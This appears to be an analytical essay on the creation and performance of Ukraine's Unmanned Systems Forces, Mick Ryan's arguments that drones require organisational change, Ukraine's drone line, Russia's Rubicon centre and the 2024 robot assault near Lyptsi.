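# Mick Ryan on Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and building new military institutions

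## Mick Ryan and the creation of Ukraine's drone branch

The Unmanned Systems Forces are a branch of Ukraine's armed forces that fights with drones in the air, on land and at sea. Ukraine launched the branch in June 2024, in the third year of Russia's full-scale invasion, and was the first country to create a separate branch for drones. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, writes about how armies adapt to new technology. He treats the branch as a leading case for his broader argument that drones and ground robots change war only when armies also change their organisations, training and doctrine, the agreed and taught account of how an army fights.

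A drone, or uncrewed system, is any vehicle with no one aboard, whether someone steers it remotely or it partly steers itself. The best-known kind in Ukraine is the small FPV ("first-person view") drone, which its operator flies using a live camera feed, often straight into a target. Naval drones are uncrewed boats and submersibles. Uncrewed ground vehicles, or ground robots, carry supplies, bring back the wounded, lay or clear mines and sometimes fight.

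### Ryan's career and interests

Ryan spent 35 years in the Australian Army. He deployed to East Timor, Iraq and southern Afghanistan, and worked as a strategist on the United States Joint Staff in the Pentagon, according to *Major General (Ret'd) Mick Ryan AM*, his biography at the Lowy Institute, the Sydney think tank where he now works. He was interested in military institutions well before Ukraine became his main subject. In 2016 he wrote the *Ryan Review*, a study of the army's education, training and doctrine.

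He retired on 27 February 2022, three days after the full-scale invasion began. His book *War Transformed*, on the future of warfare, came out that month, so he had formed its argument before the invasion. He has since used the war to test it. He then published *White Sun War*, a novel about a war over Taiwan, in 2023 and *The War for Ukraine*, a study of strategy and adaptation on both sides, in 2024. The Lowy Institute (2024) made him its Senior Fellow for Military Studies in July 2024, after he had spent a year as a nonresident fellow. He is also an adjunct fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

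Much of Ryan's running commentary appears in a newsletter, *Futura Doctrina*, which carries a regular round-up called "The Big Five" alongside longer essays. In July 2026 he wrote there about Ukraine's new military command team, Western armies' slowness to learn, and the 1942 battle of Milne Bay in New Guinea. He also reports from Ukraine, with posts from Kyiv in October 2023 and March 2025 and a series of numbered dispatches from October 2025. These visits give him access that few Western analysts have, but he often credits what he learned to unnamed senior officers, so readers cannot check his sources.

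Ryan has commercial ties to the industry he writes about, and he declares them. An article in which he criticises the Australian Army's readiness for drone warfare ends with a note that he consults for defence and security companies, "including drone company Skydio". The American manufacturer's *Maj Gen (Ret.) Mick Ryan, AO* (2024) introduces him as the company's strategic advisor. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Mick Ryan* lists his other advisory roles with the defence venture capital firm Beaten Zone, the Useful Fiction company, the British firm Janes, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy organisation in Washington.

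Ryan's ties don't refute anything he writes, but they are a good reason to look for evidence from people without them, particularly where he judges how well drones or drone units have performed. His central claim concerns organisation and training, and an army could accept it without buying any Skydio aircraft. But he also urges armies to form many more drone units, which would need drones, and SCSP published two of his main reports on the subject while he was advising it.

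### What makes a branch different from a drone unit

A drone unit inside a brigade answers to the brigade's commander. It scouts and strikes on that brigade's stretch of front, with whatever equipment the brigade can obtain. A branch serves the armed forces as a whole and has its own commander and headquarters. Its main job is usually force generation, which means recruiting, training and equipping units before they go to fight. It can also write doctrine for people outside the branch, which a brigade's drone company lacks the authority to do.

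The English word "branch" also blurs Ukraine's distinction between services (*vydy*) and separate arms (*okremi rody*). Long War Journal's *Ukraine’s new Unmanned Systems Forces takes shape*, the fullest early account of the founding, explains that the armed forces consist of three services, the Ground Forces, the Air Force and the Navy, and several separate arms. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy made the drone branch a separate arm, like the Special Operations Forces and the Support Forces. It is therefore independent of the Ground Forces but not equal to them in rank. Ukrainian officials like to compare its creation to the birth of the air force, but this overstates its formal position.

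The branch also does not command all of Ukraine's drones. The Navy, the Air Force, the National Guard and most land brigades have kept their own drone units, and drone operators remain a minority inside those brigades. Ryan counts three to five infantry battalions for every drone battalion in a Ukrainian brigade. He regards drone units at different levels as complementary. In his article on the Australian Army, he proposes drone platoons in combat units, a larger drone unit in each brigade for deeper surveillance and strikes, and an army-level force responsible for force generation, dealings with industry, learning and long-range attack. The army-level force closely resembles what Ukraine set out to build.

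In October 2026 Ukraine's Ground Forces announced a directorate within their own command called the "Drone Forces", a name easily mistaken for that of a second drone branch. Under Colonel Andrii Ostapenko, it handles recruitment, training and the development of drone units that already belong to the Ground Forces. The Unmanned Systems Forces, which are a branch, also recruit and train drone operators. Вакаренко (2026), in *У Сухопутних військах створили “Дронові сили”*, reports Ostapenko's explanation that "Drone Forces" is an internal brand and that the organisation is neither a service nor a separate arm.

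### From decree to command

On 6 February 2024, Zelenskyy signed the first decree, which instructed the cabinet and the General Staff to work out how to create a drone branch. Two days later he replaced his commander-in-chief, General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who had argued that new technology could free Ukraine from a war of attrition that favoured Russia. The change did not put the project at risk, since Zaluzhnyi's successor, Oleksandr Syrskyi, also placed great weight on drones. So does Mykhailo Drapatyi, who became Ukraine's top general in July 2026. *Ukraine General Expert in Drones, Defense Tactics Gets Top Military Job* (Korshak, 2026) reports that his preference for drones and firepower has made him popular with soldiers.

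Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi was given the task of building the branch. He was a 39-year-old combat veteran who had led a brigade after the invasion and who became a deputy commander-in-chief responsible for uncrewed systems that February. The cabinet approved a draft decree on 7 May. Defence Minister Rustem Umerov appointed Sukharevskyi commander of the new branch on 10 June, and officials presented it publicly in Kyiv the next day. The Kyiv Independent's *‘We set a precedent.’ Ukraine officially presents Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024) quotes Sukharevskyi comparing the step to the creation of air forces.

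Sources disagree about when the branch formally began. *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* (2024), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, gives 11 June. ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, cites a presidential decree of 25 June. CSIS's *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector* puts the official establishment in September. Zelenskyy has since made 11 June the branch's annual day. Ukraine announced the branch, named a commander and began recruiting before the legal and financial groundwork was finished. At the June presentation, the government had yet to send parliament the necessary law, and officials were still working on the budget.

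Sukharevskyi led the branch for about a year. Robert Brovdi, a major with the call sign "Madyar", took over on 3 June 2025. He had made his name with a drone unit known as Madyar's Birds. ICDS describes how such units grew during the war from companies to strike battalions and, for the most effective, to regiments. Madyar's Birds grew into a brigade and took a leading part in developing doctrine for fighting with drones, so Brovdi had already done in one unit much of what the branch wanted to teach the others. Judging by РИА Новости's *На Украине обсуждают отставку командира "Птиц Мадяра"* (2026), he still held the post on 28 November 2026. That item reported a rumour that Kyiv might dismiss him, which deserves little weight coming from a Russian state news agency.

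### What the branch was for

The case for the branch began with the uneven spread of drone skill and supplies. Videos of FPV drones destroying Russian armour were widely seen by early 2024, but Sukharevskyi complained that such skill existed in only some places along a front of about 1,000 kilometres. Some units were well supplied because they had famous commanders and large social media followings that brought in donations, but others were not. Private schools did much of the training, and many drone units were short of people. New tactics did not always spread, and those that did spread from below.

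In *A Conversation with Ukraine's Deputy Commander-in-Chief*, Sukharevskyi told Kabachynskyi that his remedy was a command that would collect the best practice in the air, on water and on land, turn it into unified tactics, and introduce them across the army. The branch would also recruit and train specialists, help units obtain equipment, and use information from the battlefield to guide what the state bought. It would have its own combat units for air, land and sea, and would plan operations involving uncrewed systems. Supply alone was hard, because by Sukharevskyi's figures an average brigade lost six Mavics, small commercial drones used mainly for observation, each day in daylight and about six more at night, which comes to about 360 a month.

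A body that exists to standardise can easily suppress the experiments it is supposed to spread, and Sukharevskyi was partly aware of this tension in the programme. In the same interview he called decentralisation Ukraine's key strength and said that people on the ground had the power to find their own solutions. This outlook is close to what Western armies call mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates the aim and lets them decide how to reach it. Sukharevskyi was far keener to standardise tactics and training than equipment. He defended Ukraine's many drone designs and makers, arguing that they kept any single Russian strike from halting production.

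Staffing was a more immediate difficulty. The branch had just over 3,000 personnel at its launch, and Sukharevskyi wanted its units at full combat capability by the end of 2024. He promised not to strip drone units from front-line brigades, but he also said that a fifth of the new personnel would come from existing units, hand-picked to minimise disruption. Long War Journal was justifiably sceptical. Good drone pilots and commanders were already scarce, and those worth hand-picking were presumably the ones their brigades needed most.

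The new branch's authority over long-range strikes was unclear. By mid-2024 Ukraine was regularly hitting oil refineries and air bases deep inside Russia and attacking Russian warships in the Black Sea, mostly through its military intelligence directorate and its internal security service. But Sukharevskyi described the branch as responsible for every type of drone, including those that struck refineries. At the launch, Deputy Defence Minister Ivan Havryliuk said the branch would let Ukraine reach targets in the Urals. Neither man explained who would choose the targets, or what would happen if the branch and an intelligence service wanted the same drones for different purposes.

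Events in the following year suggest that the organisations continued to operate in parallel. In January 2025 the branch announced a drone able to carry a 250-kilogram warhead more than 2,000 kilometres. But the security service carried out the most spectacular long-range attack of that period, Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025. Drones launched from inside Russia destroyed bombers at several air bases. Brovdi took command of the branch two days later.

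### What Ryan wrote about it

Ryan published many newsletter posts in 2024 but wrote surprisingly little about the branch itself. Around its launch in June, he wrote about the search for a new offensive doctrine, a security agreement between Ukraine and the United States, and the "turtle tank", a Russian tank with an improvised metal shell that protects it from drones. None of his posts that year has the Unmanned Systems Forces in its web address, which indicates that he did not think the founding needed its own essay. He may still have mentioned it in a weekly round-up, since the address would not show that.

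Ryan's main text on drones that year, *Empowering the Edge* (Hinote and Ryan, 2024), is about the transformation of American forces. He wrote it with Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force general, and SCSP published it in the same month as Zelenskyy's decree. They use the term "transformative trinity" for three things they think armies must use together: uncrewed systems, joined civil and military sensors, and digital command systems. Their companion article, *Uncrewed Systems and the Transformation of U.S. Warfighting Capacity*, starts with the Second World War and how quickly the United States remade its forces between 1940 and 1945. They use Ukraine as evidence about what others should do.

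The branch appears more plainly in SCSP's *Adaptation War*, which Ryan wrote in 2025. He uses "adaptation" to mean how a military learns from events and changes its equipment, tactics and organisation. He places "a new, independent Unmanned Systems Force" among the key wartime developments in uncrewed systems, alongside drones guided by fibre-optic cable, combat between drones, and the plan for a drone wall along the front. He gives the branch no chapter of its own, but returns to it in a single point about organisational reform. There he writes, without giving figures, that it is "slowly unifying" drone operations, electronic warfare (the jamming and deception of enemy signals) and the ways units learn, and that its design should also give manufacturers better feedback from the battlefield.

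## Why Ryan says new technology needs new organisations

Ryan's fullest statement of why drones call for new organisations is *Empowering the Edge*, which came out before the Ukrainian branch was up and running. The argument that Hinote and Ryan make there has four premises, the last of which draws on the other three:

1. Drones alone do not transform war. The transformative trinity does, because it joins drones to shared sensors and digital command systems.
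2. The trinity gives junior leaders near the fighting information as good as their headquarters has, and sometimes better, so armies must also give them more authority.
3. Armies designed their tactics, training and leadership for mostly human forces, and within a decade machines may outnumber people.
4. Armies must therefore change how they recruit, train, write doctrine and form units, as well as what they buy.

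### Information, authority and numbers

A drone that spots an enemy gun is of limited use if only its operator knows. Delta, Ukraine's digital map and command system, lets anyone with the app and a connection enter the sighting for others to see. Another program, GIS Arta, suggests how to attack the target. Hinote and Ryan cite a figure of three to five minutes between finding a target and engaging it, and they credit the combination for that speed. They also concede that many drones attack individually, each with its own operator, so the trinity describes where they think war is heading more than how every FPV strike works.

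Hinote and Ryan argue that armies should give junior commanders more authority. When an army had few reconnaissance aircraft or artillery batteries, senior headquarters controlled and rationed them. Cheap drones remove much of the reason for rationing. A junior commander can have several, can see the same map as headquarters, and also knows the local ground. Troops who gather in one place are now easy to find and hit, so junior leaders must also decide when to scatter and move, often while the enemy jams their communications. Hinote and Ryan want armies to treat mission command as the normal way of fighting rather than as a fallback for when the radio fails. Headquarters would still set the overall aim, plan operations and assess results.

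I think the "so" in the second premise is the weakest part of the argument. A network that shows a lieutenant the general's map also shows the general the lieutenant's drone feed, and the general may be tempted to interfere. Ryan wrote in 2025 that digital command allows commanders to intervene more deliberately in the pace of a fight. Brovdi's organisation, among the most productive drone organisations in the war, watches its crews closely. DroneXL, a drone news site summarising a profile in *The Economist*, describes a bunker with around a hundred screens, from which "battle captains" oversee teams working three to five kilometres behind the front. The trinity makes decentralisation possible, but an army could also use the same technology to centralise control.

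Hinote and Ryan's forecast that machines will outnumber people matters for organisation when the machines survive from one mission to the next or make some decisions themselves. Ukraine aimed to make 2.5 million drones in 2025, far more than it has soldiers, but an FPV drone that flies once and explodes is rather like a shell, and armies have long had more shells than soldiers. Hinote and Ryan expect many machines to become partners that soldiers work with, so their forecast depends more on progress in autonomy than on factory output.

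### One operator, many drones

Hinote and Ryan's example of the drone operator shows how a technical change leads to an organisational one. When they wrote, FPV drones and many naval drones needed at least one operator each, and often more. An army that wanted to use 100 of them at once had to find at least 100 trained operators, give them places to work, and protect those places from an enemy hunting for them.

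Now suppose that software lets one person direct ten drones (the number is mine, for illustration). The same 100 drones would need ten operators and fewer vulnerable control posts. The operators would run several missions at once and choose which drones scout, which strike and which serve as decoys. The army would recruit and train them more for that judgement than for skill in flying a single aircraft, and a platoon of individual pilots would no longer be the obvious unit.

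The software might not make the force smaller. Hinote and Ryan expect swarming, in which many drones work together under one operator, to increase the demand for drones. If each operator can control ten drones instead of one, but commanders want 2,000 in action instead of 100, the army needs 200 operators, twice as many as before. It also needs people to repair, arm and supply the extra drones. When visiting American generals ask Brovdi which drone is best, he replies that the best drone is an ecosystem. He counts 15 interlocking functions in his own organisation, including jamming, surveillance, mine-laying and the production of explosives.

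That answer supports Ryan's general point whether or not swarming arrives soon, because an army that buys only the aircraft still lacks the rest of the system.

### Learning as part of the organisation

*Empowering the Edge* is mostly about the kind of force an army should become. In SCSP's *Adaptation War*, Ryan discusses how an army keeps changing once the enemy starts to copy it. He reports that Ukrainian drone units can often update their software daily and their tactics every week or two, while Russia changes its battlefield tactics every two to three months. An army that relies on issuing a better manual every few years cannot keep up with that pace.

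Ryan thinks armies need a learning culture, backed by good leadership and ways to collect and spread lessons. He borrows a distinction from the military scholar Frank Hoffman between exploitation, which means using skills an army already has on problems it understands, and exploration, or looking for new skills. An army has to do both. Ryan thinks the habit of learning must start in peacetime. His example is the US Navy, whose pre-war system of learning helped it recover from Pearl Harbor and eventually learn faster than Japan.

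He also uses history to argue that technology alone rarely gives a decisive advantage. He cites Germany's faith in wonder weapons during the Second World War as a warning to people who expect drones alone to be decisive. To show how reluctant armies can be to trust new technology, he describes how the US Army gave its first aircraft to the Signal Corps because it imagined them only as a slightly faster way of carrying messages. The story is also a decent argument for a separate branch, though Ryan doesn't draw that conclusion from it, because an existing organisation may use a new machine only for its old work.

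Ryan's discussion of tactical organisation covers more than drone units. Russia abandoned its battalion tactical groups soon after its northern campaign failed in 2022, and later formed special assault detachments to attack fortifications. Ukraine added drone companies and battalions to its combat units, then extended drone units to medical and logistics organisations. In 2025 it began to group its brigades under permanent army corps in place of temporary headquarters, and had established 13 corps by July. Ryan expects the corps to improve coordination between ground forces and aircraft, particularly drones.

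Ryan distinguishes adaptation from military effectiveness. Russia used its larger population and industry to build a much bigger army, yet by mid-2025 it had taken only about another 12% of Ukraine since the full-scale invasion. He provisionally judges that adaptation had helped Ukraine more than Russia. But Russia's slow advance has many possible causes, including Western aid, minefields and poor Russian infantry. Ryan also tends to infer that an army has a learning culture because it has adapted, and then to credit the culture for the adaptation. He would need to measure culture separately to show that it was the cause.

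### The further step to a separate branch

An army could accept everything in *Empowering the Edge* without creating a drone branch. The new body Hinote and Ryan recommend is a temporary task force drawn from all the services, and they want the leaders of front-line ground units to have their own air and ground drones. They also insist that regular forces must not hand the cultural change to the reserves on the grounds that they are too busy. A separate branch raises a similar worry, because infantry and artillery officers could decide that drones are somebody else's job.

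The case for a separate branch is that it can do work for the whole force that no single brigade can. Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at CSIS, wrote in 2024 that the Unmanned Systems Forces had written a doctrine and a statute covering the use of drones from squads up to battalions. The branch was in contact with 90% of Ukraine's manufacturers of uncrewed systems and had brought more than 170 systems into front-line use. It trained soldiers on new equipment and passed soldiers' complaints to the makers. Without such a body, each brigade would have to discover the same faults and write its own rules.

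Bondar's evidence shows the value of specialist drone organisations more clearly than the need for a separate branch. She studied the Unmanned Systems Forces alongside Typhoon, a drone unit within the National Guard, and a ground robot unit within the Da Vinci Wolves Battalion. All three began with soldiers' own initiatives, were led by experienced combat commanders and worked directly with manufacturers. Typhoon and the ground robot unit did this inside older organisations. The separate branch's advantage over them was its reach across the armed forces.

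ISW argued against centralising in December 2024, when Russia was planning its own drone branch. It said independence had helped drone operators on both sides keep pace with rapid changes in drones and jamming. Moving those operators into a separate command may slow decisions and cause them to lose touch with the infantry and artillery beside them. A central buyer may also stop units from asking for the drones that suit their part of the front. ISW thought Russia also wanted to free soldiers for infantry assaults. Russian sources had complained that some companies had only 20 assault infantrymen and 70 informal drone operators, signallers and evacuation specialists.

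ISW did not object to Ukraine's arrangement, because at that time the Ukrainian branch mostly supported existing drone units and left them in place. Russia planned to disband many of its informal units and build new ones under the defence ministry. The dispute is therefore partly about what happens to the drones that brigades already have, which can differ from one branch to another.

### What the branch's results can prove

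The best-known figure for the branch's success comes from Syrskyi, then still commander-in-chief, who said in February 2026 that the unmanned forces' share of effective fire damage had risen from 4% to 33% since the summer of 2025, as Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine’s Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%*. Syrskyi had already credited the branch with every third target hit in June 2025, more than 19,600 in all, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's commander-in-chief* (2025). The two measures may not match exactly, but they imply that the branch reached about a third within weeks of Brovdi's appointment and then stayed there, rather than improving steadily over eight months or so.

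A merger probably explains most of the jump. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Armed Forces*, Syrskyi attributes the June result to combining the branch with the units of the drone line, Ukraine's plan for a continuous zone of drone cover along the front. Some of the branch's strongest formations are also older than the branch. The 427th regiment, for example, grew out of a strike drone company formed in early 2023, according to the President of Ukraine. When a command absorbs units that are already good at hitting targets, its share of the hits rises even if no unit becomes more effective.

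The starting figure of 4% is no fairer a test. Bondar found that in 2024 the branch generally had no battalions of its own, apart from small specialist groups. It mainly helped other units, whose hits did not count as its own.

According to DroneXL's account of the *Economist* profile, Brovdi says his forces make up 2% of the Ukrainian army and cause more than a third of Russian losses. Madyar's Birds alone claim one-sixth. He says his forces spend $878 on materiel for each Russian they kill, and kill 400 Russians for every Ukrainian life lost. His staff log each strike, check it on video and enter it into business software he once used to trade grain. They also direct crews to aim at soldiers, rather than vehicles or equipment, at least 30% of the time.

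These numbers have some credibility because Brovdi counts only losses that the Delta system has verified, as Mukhina (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*. But comparing them with headcount overstates what drone crews achieve on their own. Infantry hold the ground in front of the crews and force Russian soldiers to expose themselves, but get no credit for the resulting drone strikes. Critics also say that Brovdi has had funding and political backing that his predecessor never had. Ryan has warned that much of the data analysts use comes from drone units, which are always looking for more resources.

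Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* attributes 33,000 Russian casualties in December 2025 to the Unmanned Systems Forces, but that number almost certainly covers all of Ukraine's drone units. Brovdi's forces peaked that month at 388 confirmed Russian losses a day, which gives at most about 12,000 over 31 days. That would be about 36% of the total, close to the "more than a third" that Brovdi claims.

In November 2026 the branch reported hitting over 20,000 Russian soldiers, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026), compared with about 4,500 in June 2025. Better tactics may explain some of the increase, but the branch may also have had more attackers to shoot at. The General Staff put total Russian losses for the month at 68,104, the highest of the war, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Army Lost a Record 68,000 Troops in November* (2026). Weather also affects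 the count. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, notes that the daily count fell from 688 to 437 when Russia attacked under fog.

More drones also explain part of the rise in targets hit, though apparently not all of it. Ukrainian drones flew about 304,000 missions in November 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025), and about 339,000 in December, according to *More than 33,000 occupiers were neutralised by Armed Forces' USF units*. Missions rose by roughly 12%, while targets hit rose by 31%. Crews may have become more accurate or found easier targets. The totals include drone units outside the branch, so they don't measure what the separate structure added.

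A fair test would compare similar crews inside and outside the branch, using the same drones on the same stretch of front in the same weather, and none of these figures does that. I think good units and Brovdi's methods explain more of the record than the branch's legal status does. The branch may still have mattered by giving him the authority to spread those methods.

### Russia's branch and Rubicon

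Russia centralised in a different way, so it is only a rough comparison. In August 2024 its defence ministry created Rubicon, a centre that has its own combat detachments, trains instructors, tests equipment and analyses drone footage. The detachments include engineers, signallers, medics and analysts as well as operators. Russia did not create a separate drone branch until November 2025, so Rubicon's early successes cannot be evidence for the branch.

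That same month, in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, written after a visit to Ukraine in October, Ryan gave Russia a slight lead in drone innovation, a judgement he attributed to front-line Ukrainian commanders. Russia had been first to use drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. It had also standardised production around a few models, while Ukraine used dozens or even hundreds. Sukharevskyi had defended that variety, but Ryan pointed to its consequences for supply, training and production.

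Ryan's other reason was Rubicon, whose units had standardised their procedures, shared lessons better and changed tactics quickly. They concentrated on finding Ukrainian drone control posts. Their progress counts somewhat against ISW's warning that centralisation would slow Russian innovation, although ISW had allowed that Russia might solve its problems in time. It fits Ryan's broader argument, since much of Rubicon's advantage lay in organisation. In the same paper, he asks whether bureaucracy had damaged the adaptive spirit Ukraine showed in 2022, as some people he met suggested.

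The lead was small and open to dispute. In December 2025 Syrskyi said that Ukraine was again ahead in the use of FPV drones after a period of parity, according to UNN's *Unmanned systems account for up to 60 percent of enemy casualties*. Syrskyi was talking about use, while Ryan was talking about innovation, so both could have been right. Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, doubts that Russia ever overtook Ukraine, though he agrees that it closed the gap in 2025.

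By May 2026 the balance had clearly moved towards Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* reports that Rubicon had grown much larger and lowered its entry standards. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator and analyst, says a Russian drive to recruit students as operators reached only 16% of its target in four months. He also says centralisation under the new branch was taking drones and operators from Russia's combat brigades, much as ISW had feared.

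At the same time, Russian forces lost almost all access to the Starlink satellite network, a loss Lee calls truly game-changing, and the price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre-optic cable rose from about $300 to about $2,500. So nobody can say how much of the reversal was due to organisation. But according to Kyiv Post's *Syrsky*, Ukraine had expanded its branch while keeping a drone company in each battalion and a drone battalion in each brigade. If Putiata is right, Russia built its branch partly by taking drones from the brigades that needed them.

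## The drone line and ground robot units

Ukraine also took strong drone units away from some of its brigades when it set up the drone line in early 2025. That May, *Ukraine's Drone Wall* (Ryan, 2025) described the project as a continuous corridor of drones, 10 to 15 kilometres deep, along the most vulnerable parts of the front. Its main purpose was to make up for Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. Russia reportedly had more than 640,000 troops in Ukraine and could replace its losses more easily, so Ukraine hoped drones would inflict losses out of proportion to its own numbers. On quieter parts of the front, the drones would deter attacks.

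Ukraine had been extending its drone operations since 2022, and Ryan writes that a "pseudo drone wall" had been developing for some time. The new step was to plan these scattered operations as one system. Defence Minister Umerov wanted that system to include the infantry, according to Long War Journal's *Ukraine bets on unmanned systems with expansion of best drone units* (2025).

### Three attempts to start the line

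The idea of a drone line predates the Unmanned Systems Forces. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *The Drone Line* (2025), officers took a similar plan to Zaluzhnyi at the end of 2023, but he lost his post before anyone signed the orders. They tried again after Sukharevskyi's appointment in June 2024. A source in the defence leadership says the new branch rejected the plan because it preferred to strike targets 60 to 100 kilometres away and had little interest in the first 10 to 15 kilometres. Sukharevskyi was also on bad terms with Syrskyi and had to defend the concept of the branch in Syrskyi's office nearly ten times.

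The third attempt succeeded under Drapatyi, then commander of the Ground Forces. Ryan dates the announcement to March 2025, but Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Forces launching Drone Line project* shows that Umerov had already named the first five units in February. K-2, Achilles and Rarog had developed within ordinary brigades of the Ground Forces. Phoenix came from the border guards, and Madyar's Birds was already a drone brigade.

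This history suggests that creating a new branch is not enough. Ukraine had a separate drone branch, but its most ambitious front-line drone project began outside it, largely because the Ground Forces had most of the best drone units. A source in the branch told Ukrainska Pravda that people there did not understand the arrangement, and suspected that both projects existed to give the president good publicity.

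Officials used data to choose the units. Under a scheme called eScore, drone units earn points for Russian losses confirmed on video and exchange the points for more drones and other weapons. Few people had known how effective Phoenix was, but the rankings brought it to the planners' attention. The commander of Phoenix recalled that the state then gave each regiment about 4 billion hryvnias (roughly $96 million), and Madyar's Birds 6 billion. The units also got priority at training centres.

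According to the planners, Russia tends to break through where a weak brigade stands next to a strong one, forcing the strong brigade to retreat to avoid encirclement. Drone line units would therefore form a second line behind the weaker infantry. They would stay on one stretch of front for a long time, learn its terrain, and eventually train the brigades in front of them. Most Russian losses to drones were occurring within 5 kilometres of the front, and the planners wanted to extend that distance to at least 10.

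The drone line's five units were not meant to fight alike. A source in the Ground Forces command said that competition drove progress and that contact between the units would spread whatever worked. Sukharevskyi had wanted unified tactics, but the drone line relied more on money, rankings and imitation to get the army to learn.

The plan was meant to protect weak infantry, but at least at first it made some of that infantry weaker by taking drone units from their brigades. The 54th Brigade, which had produced K-2, found it much harder to hold its positions afterwards.

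### From five units to a network

On 20 June 2025, about two weeks after Brovdi took over the branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces announced a command group to unite their units with those of the drone line, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine unites Unmanned Systems Forces with top 'Drone Line' units*. The units that had started in the Ground Forces later transferred to the branch. By October, Brovdi had doubled Madyar's Birds and expanded K-2 from a regiment into a brigade, and he planned to more than double the wider grouping's personnel, according to ArmyInform's *From regiments to brigades* (2025).

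By spring 2026 Achilles and Rarog were brigades too, while Phoenix still belonged to the border guards. The Ukrainian defence ministry's *Drone Line* counts more than 1,000 crews in the project and lists seven other units of the Unmanned Systems Forces that the project supports. The Netherlands had provided $880 million for drones. The ministry credits the line with one in four targets hit at the front, but that figure includes hits by units the project only supports, so it overlaps heavily with the branch's own results.

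Spread evenly along 1,200 kilometres of active front, a thousand crews would provide only about one per kilometre, and fewer would be on duty at any time because crews need rest. A working zone also needs separate crews for reconnaissance, FPV drones and bombers. Ryan wrote in SCSP's *Adaptation War* of a single contiguous zone along the entire eastern front, but Ukrainska Pravda expected the units to concentrate on the hardest sectors, above all in Donetsk region. The brigades' own drones fill some of the gaps, but coverage was probably always going to be uneven.

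According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026), Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army started its own "Drone Line" in summer 2025, partly in response to the Ukrainian project whose name it borrowed, though the two projects differed.

### A new concept or a Maginot Line

In his subtitle, Ryan asks whether the drone wall is a revolutionary concept or a modern Maginot Line. The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France built along its border with Germany in the 1930s, partly because it had fewer men of military age than Germany. In 1940 the main German attack went round it. People now use the name for any expensive defence that gives false confidence.

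There is some resemblance, since Ukraine is also using equipment and prepared positions to make up for a shortage of men. The plan to station drone units in fixed sectors makes the resemblance closer, because an attacker can learn which sectors are strong and go elsewhere. But drone crews, unlike forts, can move, and their drones reach well into Russian-held ground. Ukraine can also change its drones and tactics within weeks.

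Russia has responded by sending infantry through the zone on foot. In his CSIS paper of November 2025, Ryan reports that vehicles could hardly move within 15 kilometres of the front because of both sides' drones. Russian infantry advanced in teams of two to four, and sometimes one at a time under thermal blankets. Ukrainian positions could be 1,000 metres apart and generally had no second position behind them. Once a Russian team found a gap, others followed and went looking for headquarters and drone operations centres, which Rubicon was also hunting from the air. Ukrainian commanders called the method "1,000 bites", and a deep Russian penetration near Pokrovsk showed that it could work.

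The drone line was vulnerable because there were too few soldiers on the ground in front of the drone crews, which is not the weakness the Maginot comparison identifies. The drones did a good deal to prevent massed armoured attacks. The line can slow an advance and inflict losses, but without infantry it cannot reliably stop a handful of men from walking past at night or in fog and attacking the operators. It was new mainly in its organisation. Ukraine chose units by their results, gave them a permanent sector, and made them responsible for supporting other units' infantry.

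### The assault near Lyptsi

The drones that stop armoured attacks also make it dangerous for an army to supply or relieve its troops. Ground robots are one way round this problem, because they can carry far more than small aerial drones and no one dies when one is lost.

Ukraine's best-known early experiment with ground robots took place in December 2024 near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. The 13th National Guard Brigade, known as Khartiia, attacked a fortified Russian position using only remotely operated machines in the assault itself. Its commander had asked several drone units whether they could organise such an attack within a week. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) reports that an officer with the call sign "Mathematician" said he had not expected the attack to succeed.

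The crews rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the attack. Reconnaissance drones watched the battlefield while bombers and FPV drones attacked. On the ground, some robots fired machine guns and others drove up to Russian positions and exploded. Pilots in different places followed a shared video feed. The attack took an hour or two, and intercepted Russian communications suggested panic among the defenders.

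Accounts disagree about the size of the force. Mathematician said it had about 30 drones and fewer than 100 soldiers, including pilots, planners and support staff. The US Army analyst Boyer (2025), in *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*, counts more than 50 uncrewed systems. Boyer also dates the planning to July 2024, which makes sense if he includes the months the brigade spent learning to use and repair its robots. The attack moved soldiers out of danger but did not save much labour, since by Mathematician's figures it needed up to three people for every drone.

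Mud caused most of the trouble. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*, the platoon's chief sergeant says one explosive robot got stuck on its way to the target and a robot with a gun turret got stuck on its way back. Russian mortars and drones attacked the robots but destroyed none. The brigade's planners also wanted better coordination between air and ground crews and better management of communications. Boyer takes the lack of losses to Russian fire as a sign that the attackers had suppressed the defences. Surprise may explain it just as well, since the brigade's officers say the Russians did not expect ground robots. Later defenders would expect them.

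Infantry moved in as soon as the robots finished, and Ukraine still held the position two months later. The robots could destroy a shelter or drive people out of it, but they could not search the ruins, dig in, or deal with anything the cameras had missed. Most of these details come from the brigade, which had reason to make its experiment look good, though its officers openly acknowledged the infantry's role.

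In posts on 22 December 2024, Ryan pointed out that the assault was not fully autonomous and argued that such machines fail unless institutions change. Details published later support both points. Each drone had its own operator, and the brigade had to work out routes, checkpoints and communications that no manual covered. Its robot platoon also judged people by skill more than rank, which helped it learn quickly.

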